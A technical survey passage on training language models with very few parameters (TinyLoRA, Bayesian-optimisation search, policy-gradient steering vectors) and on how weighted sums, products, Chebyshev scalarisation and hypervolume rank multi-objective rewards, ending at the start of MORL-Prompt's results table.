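Even the smallest LoRA module trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduce this with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

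$$W' = W + U \Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + \cdots + v_u P_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits $W$ into a sum of simple matrices. Each one measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength and writes it along one output direction. TinyLoRA keeps the two with the largest strengths, and $M$ mixes them. $M$ is a weighted sum of fixed random two-by-two matrices $P_i$, and training adjusts only the coefficients $v_i$. Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients, which reduces the total number of trained parameters to 13 or even 1.

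TinyLoRA adds a learned update to the large model's own weights instead of training a separate network. The update changes millions of weights across the model, but 13 learned numbers determine all the changes. The model is frozen only in the sense that its original weights stay stored and removing the update restores them.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the GSM8K word problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. However, for a second experiment they took their baseline scores from earlier work, which reports 88.2% on GSM8K for the same untrained model. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore come from adapting to the prompt or answer format.

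The second experiment trained on harder problems and tested on six benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter instruction model 66% of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave it 87%. The math model got only 70% of the gain from full training with 392 trained parameters.

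### Why supervised training and small models need more

Supervised training on worked solutions, which teaches a model to predict each token of a given text, improves accuracy much less than reinforcement learning does with the same 13 parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 83% with 13 parameters and only 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

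They explain the gap by how much information the model must absorb under each method. A worked solution contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, but also one writer's wording and layout, and supervised training treats every token as equally important. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per attempt. Features unrelated to success are equally common in good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel over many samples.

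This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the supervised solutions came from outside the model. Other work suggests that the choice of text to imitate matters a lot. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained LoRA adapters to copy the token probabilities of models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models' accuracy after training on 100 problems, with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. They are far larger than TinyLoRA, but training them required no reward.

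Small models also gain less from tiny updates. In the table, training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-weight model 29% of the full gain, less than half the share that the larger model got from 13. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of peak performance, and they expect models with trillions of weights to need only a handful for many tasks. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and training fewer than five barely improved them. One possible reason is that Qwen's original training data contained similar problems.

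### LlMBO: a search in place of the gradient

With only a few numbers to set, one can search for good values directly. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of a few dials when each test is slow and noisy. Their October 2026 system, LlMBO, repeats this cycle:

1. Apply one candidate setting of TinyLoRA's coefficients and let the model answer 256 training problems once each.
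2. Add the share of correct answers to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Use these predictions to choose the next candidate from a region around the best setting so far. The region grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures.

LlMBO's search computes no gradients, so it needs no more memory than running the model and uses about 30% of GRPO's training computation. Kulkarni and colleagues gave both methods the same random matrices and about the same number of generated answers. On MATH-500, LlMBO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points with one, two and four trained parameters, while GRPO improved it by 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9. With eight parameters, LlMBO no longer led. With 256, it was 4.7 points behind GRPO on average across Qwen2.5-7B and its math version, because its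 budget was too small to search that many dimensions.

LlMBO can also maximise any score that a program can compute, including accuracy under greedy decoding, which GRPO cannot train on because it needs varied samples. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest using LlMBO to balance accuracy against answer length, but have not tested this.

Their GRPO baselines may be more informative than the search. They trained TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. Training up to four parameters added at most 1.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, training 256 parameters raised MATH-500 accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA with 81 million. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model behind the 13-parameter headline result, gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500 even with LoRA, whereas Morris and colleagues list a 13.6-point gain from full training. The training and test conditions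 differed, but a gap this large again suggests that the headline result depends heavily on how one measures the untrained model.

### Policy Gradient Steering: a vector from one gradient estimate

Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors take hundreds of training steps. In *Policy Gradient Steering* (July 2026), Poupart, Beynier and Maudet compute a steering vector from a single batch of scored attempts. They tested the method on networks that play games and have not applied it to language models.

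The objective is a temporary preference that the network's original training did not include, such as taking one of two equally good routes. A reward function scores each recorded attempt by that preference. The steering vector is then

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \rho_t\, A_t\, \nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \,\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the network took after observing $o_t$, and $h$ is the activation to steer. The advantage $A_t$ is the total reward from that moment on, minus a baseline. The factor $\rho_t$ is 1 if the network itself produced the attempts and otherwise corrects for the policy that did. This is the ordinary policy gradient, taken with respect to an activation instead of a weight. During use, the program adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, with the strength set by

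$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}.$$

The quantity $v^\top F v$ measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to a small step along $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is the user's limit on KL divergence from the original policy.

Poupart and colleagues show why subtracting average activations can fail. Where two routes fork, the network receives the same input whichever one it then takes, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The activations differ only after the choice, but the gradient distinguishes the two actions at the fork. In a small grid world, steering both hidden layers raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.86. Three methods based on contrasting activations left it between 0.41 and 0.49.

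In chess, steering vectors in six blocks of Maia-1500, a network that imitates human players, steered it towards forks, pins and skewers (three kinds of tactical attack). Each kind needed 40 puzzles. The vectors for all three contain 1,152 numbers in total, compared with 663,552 for fine-tuning, and improved the prediction of the right move about as much. Adding all three together increased every gain by at least half. But these objectives help one another, so the test provides little evidence about combining rewards that conflict.

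Steering was less reliable in football. It raised completed passes from 6 to 30 per match for a team that seldom passed, but the same objective cut them from 70 to 28 for a team that already passed frequently. Poupart and colleagues conclude that choosing which recorded matches to use is a central difficulty.

### Does training only bring out existing ability?

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to store instructions for arithmetic, so most of what the model needs to solve the problems must already be in its original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes the style of the response, for instance by making it longer. On this view, training elicits a latent ability, one that the model has but seldom uses without prompting.

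*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of the response raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% without any training. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides another kind of evidence by repeatedly sampling answers to 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. On average, 23.5% of its attempts succeeded, which is too many for lucky guessing to explain most of the successes, although it may have solved a few of the hardest problems by chance or faulty reasoning.

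Image generators show the same pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) fitted constant vectors to imitate six image models trained by reinforcement learning, and recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the gain in reward. The vectors don't depend on the prompt, yet they help the frozen generator spell whatever words the user requests, so the frozen network must supply the part that is specific to each prompt.

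Some results, including those above for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, suggest that small updates fall well short of full training on tasks where full training clearly succeeds. That would weaken the case for elicitation. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than twelve kinds of adapter on models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, full training raised the average score from 40.5 to 44.9, while VeRA, which trains only scaling factors, reached 40.7. A tiny update may have little left to bring out once a model already has the right style.

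But an adapter may fail for reasons other than having too few parameters. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method in this comparison, whereas Morris and colleagues chose the best rate for each size. The form of the update matters too. In Yin and colleagues' test, DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6 and beat full training. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that ordinary LoRA was fairly stable with thin matrices but collapsed with wider ones, while DoRA remained stable.

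Stronger counter-evidence would be a model learning to solve problems that it previously could not solve in any number of attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains within 128 attempts when the original training data covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding each correct intermediate step led a model to combine partial solutions into new ones and raised its exact-match rate above 90%.

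Mathematics is a favourable test for tiny updates because the models' training data contains so much of it. An advisor gave no significant improvement in mathematics, since the large model already had knowledge of the domain. Training a steering vector or TinyLoRA on a task that is rare in the training data, and comparing the results with full training, would show more directly how much of the gain depends on the frozen model's existing knowledge.

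## What weighted sums, products and indicators each reward

Whether a steering policy writes text, shifts logits or adds vectors, its training algorithm needs one number per output. When there are several rewards, the formula behind that number determines which outputs training favours. Three invented outputs, scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, show how much depends on it:

- A = (0.9, 0.3) is helpful but fairly harmful.
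- B = (0.3, 0.9) is harmless but of little use.
- C = (0.55, 0.55) is moderately good on both.

None of them dominates another.

### Weighted sums never choose C

The usual formula is the weighted sum. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness,

$$S(A) = 0.3 + 0.6w, \qquad S(B) = 0.9 - 0.6w, \qquad S(C) = 0.55.$$

At $w = 0.5$, A and B both score 0.6, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. C therefore never comes first, and a user who wants a balanced answer can't get it by adjusting the weights.

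On a plot of the two scores, outputs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outwards, and the last output it touches is the one with the highest sum. The line from A to B passes through (0.6, 0.6), and C lies below this line. If C scored (0.65, 0.65), it would come first for any $w$ between 0.42 and 0.58.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, give the general rule that weighted sums find points on all parts of a Pareto front only if the front is convex, here meaning that it bulges outwards without dents. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, write that weighted sums tend to find only the extremes of a front that curves inwards all the way.

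Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced trade-offs, even on a convex front. The best point for a given pair of weights is where the slope of the front matches their ratio, and the slope may change slowly in one place and quickly in another. On the front $v_2 = 1 - v_1^2$, for example, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first objective give first scores of 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1. The last two weights give the same output, and none of the five gives a score between 0.5 and 1. To get a first score of 0.75, the user would have to know to choose a weight of 0.6.

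The scale of each reward also affects the result of a weighted sum. If all the harmlessness scores are doubled and the weights stay equal, B wins outright with 1.05, ahead of C with 0.825 and A with 0.75. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) trained all of GPT-2's parameters to write long, positive film reviews and found it hard to balance the two rewards with a fixed weighted sum.

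### Products depend on where zero is

Multiplying the scores gives 0.27 for A and B and 0.3025 for C, so C ranks first. In a product, the gain from raising one score is proportional to the other score. Raising A's harmlessness by 0.1 adds 0.09 to its product, while raising its helpfulness by 0.1 adds only 0.03. In an equally weighted sum, both changes would add the same amount.

The differences look small, but GRPO magnifies them because it divides by the standard deviation. If A, B and C form one group, their advantages are:

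| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Product | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

The two formulas push the policy in exactly opposite directions.

Doubling one objective's scores doubles every product, so it doesn't change the ranking by product. Adding a constant to the scores can change that ranking, although it doesn't affect the ranking by weighted sum. A product is the area of the rectangle with opposite corners at an output's reward vector and the reference point, here (0, 0). Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) has the same effect as adding 1 to every score. A's product becomes $1.9 \times 1.3 = 2.47$ and C's becomes $1.55^2 = 2.4025$, so A and B now beat C.

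Expanding the product shows why. With the reference point at $(-t, -t)$,

$$(v_1 + t)(v_2 + t) = v_1 v_2 + t\,(v_1 + v_2) + t^2.$$

The last term is the same for every output. As $t$ grows, the middle term outweighs the first, and the product ranks outputs almost as a plain sum would. The product switches to the sum's ranking of A and C at $t = 0.325$. If the reference point is further away on one objective, the middle term is an unequally weighted sum. With the reference point at (−10, −30), it is $30v_1 + 10v_2$, so the greater distance on harmlessness puts more weight on helpfulness.

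This matters in practice because many reward models produce scores with no natural zero. A designer who adds a constant to make the scores positive is choosing a reference point, perhaps without noticing. Leaving them negative is worse, since an output scoring −0.6 on both objectives has a product of 0.36 and would beat C. Counting every score below the reference point as zero prevents this, but if every output in a group falls short on at least one objective, they all get a reward of zero and GRPO learns nothing from that group.

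Products can also miss balanced outputs. If C scored (0.5, 0.5), no other output would dominate it, but its product of 0.25 would be lower than A's. A user could weight the objectives with exponents, as in $v_1^{w} v_2^{1-w}$, but no exponents would put this version of C first.

### Chebyshev scalarisation scores the worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation can select any output on the Pareto front. It measures how far an output falls short of the ideal point $z^*$, which combines the best attainable score on each objective, and looks only at the largest weighted shortfall:

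$$\text{minimise} \quad \max_j\; \lambda_j\,(z^*_j - v_j).$$

In the example, the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9). A reaches it on helpfulness but falls 0.6 short on harmlessness, while C falls 0.35 short on each. C therefore ranks first with equal weights, and it stays first as long as helpfulness has between 37% and 63% of the total weight. Emmerich and Deutz state that every non-dominated vector is optimal for some choice of weights, provided the ideal point is properly chosen. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a reinforcement-learning method with a critic around this formula.

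With equal weights, the formula equals the additive epsilon indicator between an output and the ideal point, (0.9, 0.9). This indicator is the smallest amount that must be added to every score to reach the ideal point. The robust decoding method of Son and colleagues is closely related because its opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score.

Because only the largest shortfall counts, improving another score may not raise the reward. An output that scored (0.8, 0.55) would dominate C, yet both have a largest shortfall of 0.35. The usual remedy, described by Emmerich and Deutz, is to add a small multiple of the plain sum to break such ties.

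### Average the outputs or average the scores?

A policy produces many outputs, so we can also compare policies by their average rewards. Suppose one policy always produces C and another produces A or B with equal probability. The second policy's average reward vector is (0.6, 0.6), which dominates C's, even though neither A nor B is balanced.

| Measure | Always C | A or B at random |
|---|---|---|
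| Average reward vector | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two averages | 0.3025 | 0.36 |
| Average of the products | 0.3025 | 0.27 |

With a weighted sum, it doesn't matter whether one combines the scores before or after averaging them, but with a product the order decides which policy wins. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, study the order used in the last row, combining before averaging, which they call expected scalarised return. GRPO also combines first because it needs a reward for each output, so training on a product favours the policy that always writes C.

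Peng and colleagues study tasks in which rewards accumulate over many steps. The best next action can then depend on the rewards the agent has already received, since a point of harmlessness is worth more when the agent already has plenty of helpfulness. Their method therefore tracks the rewards so far. A steering policy whose output is scored only at the end does not have this problem.

RLPrompt's final test multiplied scores before averaging, whereas the tests of PARM and UniARM averaged scores before computing hypervolume. A model that gave half its users A and the other half B would therefore have looked balanced in the PARM and UniARM tests.

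### When randomness rescues weighted sums

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of attainable averages is convex if policies may choose actions at random, in tasks with finitely many states and actions where later rewards count for less. Every point on the Pareto front of averages is therefore optimal for some weighted sum. Many researchers had believed that weighted sums could not find all the good policies, because the set might have an irregular shape. C is not on the Pareto front, because the random mixture of A and B dominates it.

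A weighted sum may still fail to find the mixture. At $w = 0.5$, always writing A, always writing B and every mixture of the two score 0.6, so training could end with any of them. At $w = 0.51$, the best policy is to write A every time. Lu and colleagues identify both problems in existing algorithms. Nearly all points on the front require a random policy, but most algorithms favour deterministic ones, and the weights that would select a random policy would have to be set too precisely to find in practice.

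They fix this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is highest when its choices are most random. If the policy chooses only between A and B and the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.1, the best policy is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(A) - S(B))/0.1}}.$$

The policy writes A 50% of the time at $w = 0.5$, 53% at $w = 0.51$ and 77% at $w = 0.6$, so the user's weights now change the mixture gradually. The KL penalty in language-model training has the same effect, since it contains an entropy term. But a larger entropy bonus pulls the policy further from the original objectives.

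Lu and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots, where it beat two earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between training runs. On one robot, the largest of four entropy bonuses lowered final performance. They used only weights fairly close to equal and scored each method by the weighted sum, so the test does not show how well their method covers the rest of the front.

Randomness makes weighted sums work when only the total over many outputs matters. For example, a company with a fixed computing budget can answer some questions at length and others briefly, as long as the average computing use and quality are acceptable. Randomness doesn't help when each output has to be acceptable by itself. A user who asks for tax advice and is told to commit fraud isn't helped if the next user gets harmless advice. A policy that isn't random can produce the same mix of outputs by writing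 A for every question on one topic and B for every question on another.

### Hypervolume rates a set

Scalarisation formulas are suited to a user who can state a preference in advance. If users would rather see several options and then choose, what matters is the quality of the whole set, which hypervolume measures. Mukherjee and colleagues compute it by adding the areas of the outputs' rectangles, subtracting the overlap of each pair, adding back the overlap of each triple, and so on. Measured from (0, 0), A and B together cover

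$$0.27 + 0.27 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45,$$

while C alone covers 0.3025. A set of two specialised outputs can thus rate higher than a balanced one. Adding C to the pair brings the total to 0.5125, because C covers a square with sides of 0.25 that neither A nor B reaches.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines an output's contribution as the hypervolume that the set would lose without it. In the set of three, A and B each contribute 0.105 and C contributes 0.0625, so a reward based on contributions would favour A and B over C. A reward based on each output's own hypervolume, which is its product, would favour C because C's is the largest.

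C adds 0.3025 to the hypervolume of an empty set, 0.1375 to that of a set containing A, and 0.0625 to that of a set containing A and B. Hypervolume always has such diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that picking outputs one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, gives at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume for a set of that size. In the example, this procedure picks C and then A or B, for a total of 0.4075, which is 91% of what A and B cover.

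A policy that has learned to produce C reliably would fare badly under contributions. If two outputs in a group have the same reward vector, removing one of them loses nothing, so both contribute zero. A group of eight copies of C would get eight zero rewards. Contributions reward variety within a group, which is useful for building a set of options but not for a policy that should give one dependable answer. (Later sections cover experiments with products, hypervolume and contributions as rewards.)

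Hypervolume became popular largely because it agrees with dominance. One set dominates another if it has an equal or better vector for every vector in the other set, but not the reverse. The dominating set then has a strictly larger hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues write that only indicators based on hypervolume have this property. It holds only for vectors that beat the reference point on every objective. Rescaling an objective, together with the reference point, doesn't change the ranking of sets. A set chosen to maximise hypervolume also summarises the front well. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), as the set grows, its worst-case approximation of any front becomes as good as that of any other set of the same size.

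### The reference point and the outer outputs

Moving the reference point changes how much the specialised outputs count. C adds 0.0625 to the set of three for any reference point at or below (0.3, 0.3), because A and B enclose the square that it adds. A adds a rectangle that extends down to the reference point. When the reference point is $(q, q)$, the rectangle's area is $0.35 \times (0.3 - q)$, which is 0.105 for (0, 0) and 0.455 for (−1, −1). For (0.25, 0.25) it is 0.0175, and C alone then covers 0.09, more than the 0.0625 that A and B cover together.

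Guerreiro and colleagues report that, on a straight front, the set with the largest hypervolume is evenly spaced between two outer points, whose positions depend partly on the reference point. For example, if the front runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the set has two members, the best set is (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) when the reference point is (0, 0). When the reference point is (−1, −1), the best set is the two ends of the front, each of which scores zero on one objective. A distant reference point therefore favors extreme specialists in a set, but for a single output it makes the product behave like a sum.

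A very distant reference point also causes rounding errors. Guerreiro and colleagues warn against computing a contribution by subtracting one large hypervolume from another. With the reference point at (−1000, −1000), A and B together cover an area of about a million. At that size, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, which equals C's entire contribution.

Researchers often train with a scalarisation and use hypervolume only to compare the results. *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, a study of molecule design by reinforcement learning, does this with the same reference point for every method, which is necessary for the hypervolumes to be comparable.

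### The cost of computing hypervolume

The inclusion-exclusion method takes one term for every non-empty subset of outputs, which is 31 terms for five outputs and 65,535 for sixteen. Faster methods exist when there are only a few objectives. With two objectives, a program can sort the outputs by one score, cut the covered area into strips and add up their areas.

The number of objectives is the harder limit on calculating hypervolume exactly. According to the 2013 paper on reference points, the running time of any exact algorithm must grow faster than every polynomial in the number of objectives, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Random sampling can instead estimate hypervolume, as *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) notes. For two or three rewards and a group of sixteen outputs, an exact calculation takes almost no compute compared with running a language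 model.

### Hypervolume as an average of scalarisations

Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, show that hypervolume is itself an average over scalarisations. For two objectives, one can see this by drawing a ray from the reference point (0, 0) at an angle $\theta$ to the helpfulness axis. Its direction is $\lambda = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The ray leaves the rectangle of a vector $v$ as soon as it passes either $v_1$ or $v_2$, at a distance of

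$$\min\!\left(\frac{v_1}{\lambda_1}, \frac{v_2}{\lambda_2}\right).$$

It leaves the whole covered region at the largest of these distances, $R(\theta)$. The standard formula for area in polar coordinates then gives

$$\text{HV} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\pi/2} R(\theta)^2\, d\theta = \frac{\pi}{4}\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R(\theta)^2\big].$$

For $J$ objectives and a reference point $q$, the result is

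$$\text{HV}(V; q) = c_J\; \mathbb{E}_\lambda\left[\max_{v \in V}\; \min_j \left(\max\!\Big(0, \frac{v_j - q_j}{\lambda_j}\Big)\right)^{J}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a random direction with no negative components and $c_J$ is a constant that depends only on the number of objectives. Each direction defines one scalarisation, which is a Chebyshev formula apart from the power $J$, and which measures upwards from a poor reference point instead of downwards from the ideal. The next table gives the squared distances for three directions.

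| Angle of the ray | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.868 | 0.096 | 0.324 |
| 45° | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.605 |
| 75° | 0.096 | 0.868 | 0.324 |

C is best for directions between 28.6° and 61.4°, a little over a third of the range, and A and B share the rest. The two families overlap because a product is the hypervolume of a single output, and the hypervolume of a set is an average of the best scores its members achieve under many scalarisations.

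A program can also use the formula to make an estimate by drawing random directions, finding the best output for each and averaging the results. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of directions, but the number of directions required for Zhang and Golovin's guarantee rises steeply with the number of objectives.

Zhang and Golovin also used random scalarisations to search for good trade-offs on pairs of standard mathematical test functions. Hypervolume scalarisations did slightly better than weighted sums, but the difference was hard to see where the front was nearly convex. Each search ran for only 70 steps with five repeats, and they say that a front designed to curve inwards would have made a better test.

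The formula takes the maximum inside the average, so a different output can score highest in each direction. Suppose we train a policy by drawing a direction at random at each step and using its scalarisation as the reward, without giving the policy that direction as an input. An output's expected reward is then its average over all directions, which, by the same formula applied to a single vector, is $4/\pi$ times the product of its two scores. The policy would therefore learn to write C, exactly as if it had trained on the product. To learn A for some directions, B for others and C for those in between, it would need the direction as an input, much as PARM's guide receives the user's weights.

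## MORL-Prompt: averages, products and hypervolume compared

The formulas in the previous section rank the same outputs differently, but the examples there don't show how much the choice of formula matters in training. *MORL-Prompt* (Jafari, Mekala and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small steering policy, training four versions of RLPrompt's prompt-writing network that differed only in how three rewards were combined.

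### The set-up

The policy is again a perceptron with 3.1 million weights inside a frozen distilGPT-2, and it learns by soft Q-learning. One training step runs in this order:

1. For one input sentence, the policy samples eight prompts of five tokens each.
2. A second frozen model reads the sentence with each prompt and writes 128 outputs per prompt.
3. Three scoring programs rate every output.
4. The training program combines the scores and updates the perceptron.

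A step therefore needs 1,024 outputs, and a run of 12,000 steps needs about 12 million. Each experiment took 20 to 24 hours on an A6000 GPU. Jafari and colleagues ran every version with three random seeds and reported the averages.

In the first task, GPT-2 rewrites modern English in the style of Shakespeare, with 100 training sentences. BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's activations, measures how much of the content survives. One classifier scores the Shakespearean style, and another scores how positive the sentence sounds. In the second task, flan-T5-small translates German into English, with 200 training sentences. The scores are BERTScore and BLEU, both measured against a reference translation, and positive sentiment again. Translations don't normally need to sound positive, and Jafari and colleagues call such tasks hypothetical. They added sentiment as a competing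 objective because standard tools can measure it.

### Objective collapse

The usual training signal is the average of the rewards. Training on it can raise some rewards and sacrifice others while the average still looks good, a problem Jafari and colleagues call *objective collapse*.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule that explains how this happens. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards a higher combined score $S$, the expected reward on objective $j$ changes by approximately

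$$\eta\,\text{Cov}(v_j, S).$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with a high combined score also tend to score well on objective $j$. If it is negative, that objective gets worse.

Suppose style scores average 0.7 with a variance of 0.04, content scores average 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and the covariance between them is −0.015, because heavily archaic sentences lose the meaning. If the combined score is the average of the two, then

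$$\text{Cov}(\text{content}, S) = \frac{0.01 - 0.015}{2} = -0.0025, \qquad \text{Cov}(\text{style}, S) = \frac{0.04 - 0.015}{2} = 0.0125.$$

Training lowers content, raises style and increases the average. Style wins mainly because it varies more between outputs.

For small variations, a product behaves like a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is the other's average score, so content has weight 0.7 and style has weight 0.2. The product's covariance with content becomes $0.7 \times 0.01 - 0.2 \times 0.015 = 0.004$, and its covariance with style becomes $0.2 \times 0.04 - 0.7 \times 0.015 = -0.0025$, so training now gives up some style to recover content.

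Lu and Jiang also found severe collapse in experiments that trained the whole language model. When they rewarded a model for short and faithful summaries as well as for covering the article, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their rule, which describes the effect of one small step and not the result of hundreds, doesn't account for that case, since the covariance for coverage was seldom negative.

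### Three ways to score a prompt

Each prompt has 128 outputs, and each output $i$ has a reward vector $v^{(i)}$ with three scores. Three of the four versions turn all of these into one reward for the prompt:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_i \frac{v_1^{(i)} + v_2^{(i)} + v_3^{(i)}}{3}, \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_i v_1^{(i)} v_2^{(i)} v_3^{(i)}, \qquad R_{\text{HV}} = \text{HV}\big(\{v^{(1)}, \ldots, v^{(128)}\};\, 0\big).$$

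The first extends RLPrompt's method to three rewards. The second, the expected product, multiplies each output's scores before averaging, which favours balanced outputs. The third is the hypervolume of the prompt's outputs, measured from a reference point of zero on every score.

Hypervolume is at least as large as the product of the best single output's scores, however bad the other 127 outputs are. With two objectives, a prompt whose outputs all score (0.5, 0.5) has a hypervolume and an expected product of 0.25. If one output scores (0.9, 0.9) instead, the hypervolume rises to 0.81, but the expected product rises only to 0.254. A second prompt whose outputs all score (0.8, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.64, so training on hypervolume would favor the first prompt, although 127 of its 128 outputs are worse.

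Jafari and colleagues call this the dominant outlier effect, and they added the expected product to their comparison because it is less sensitive to outliers. The effect also makes the reward noisy. If a prompt produces an excellent output 1% of the time, 128 samples contain at least one in about 72% of steps, so the same prompt would earn 0.81 in most steps and 0.25 in the rest. Someone who generates many outputs and keeps the best might accept this, because for that use the best output is what counts. But a user who receives a single output would not. Jafari and colleagues did not measure how often outliers distorted the reward in their own training runs. (Hypervolume can also favour a mixture of specialised outputs, as the previous section explained.)

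### MGDA: looking for a step that helps every objective

The fourth version never combines the rewards into one number. The multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, computes a separate loss for each objective and looks for a change in the weights that reduces all the losses. If $g_i$ is the gradient of loss $i$, MGDA solves

$$\min_{d,\,\alpha}\; \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top d \le \alpha \text{ for every } i.$$

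Here $d$ is the step, and $g_i^\top d$ is the rate at which it changes loss $i$, with negative values meaning improvement. The variable $\alpha$ is therefore the result for the objective that improves least, and the squared length keeps the step finite. The solution is a weighted combination of the gradients,

$$d = -\sum_i \lambda_i g_i,$$

with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible.

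For example, if two losses have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), their shortest combination is (0.3, 0.9), with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and both losses fall at a rate of 0.9. An equal average would be (1.5, 0.5), and the losses would fall at rates of 4.5 and 0.5.

The example also shows a weakness of MGDA that *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The objective with the smallest gradient controls the step, and a small gradient often means that this objective has little room left to improve. If the second gradient shrinks to (0, 0.1), MGDA improves both objectives at a rate of only about 0.01, even though the first could still improve quickly.

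MGDA stops at a Pareto stationary point, where no step improves every objective at once. The objectives need not be balanced there. A policy that always writes output A from the previous section, which is helpful but harmful, is already at such a point because any change would make it less helpful. MGDA is designed to avoid making any objective worse in the next step, but it does nothing to reverse losses from earlier training.

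The guarantee is even weaker in MORL-Prompt. Jafari and colleagues estimate the gradients from samples, so a step that reduces every estimated loss may increase a true one. Also, a lower soft Q-learning loss means that the prompts' probabilities better match the exponential of their rewards, which isn't quite the same as a higher average reward.

### The results

The next table gives the average scores for all four methods. The version that trains on the average of the rewards is called "Sum" to avoid confusion with the last column.

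| Task | Method | Content | Style or BLEU | Sentiment | Expected product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
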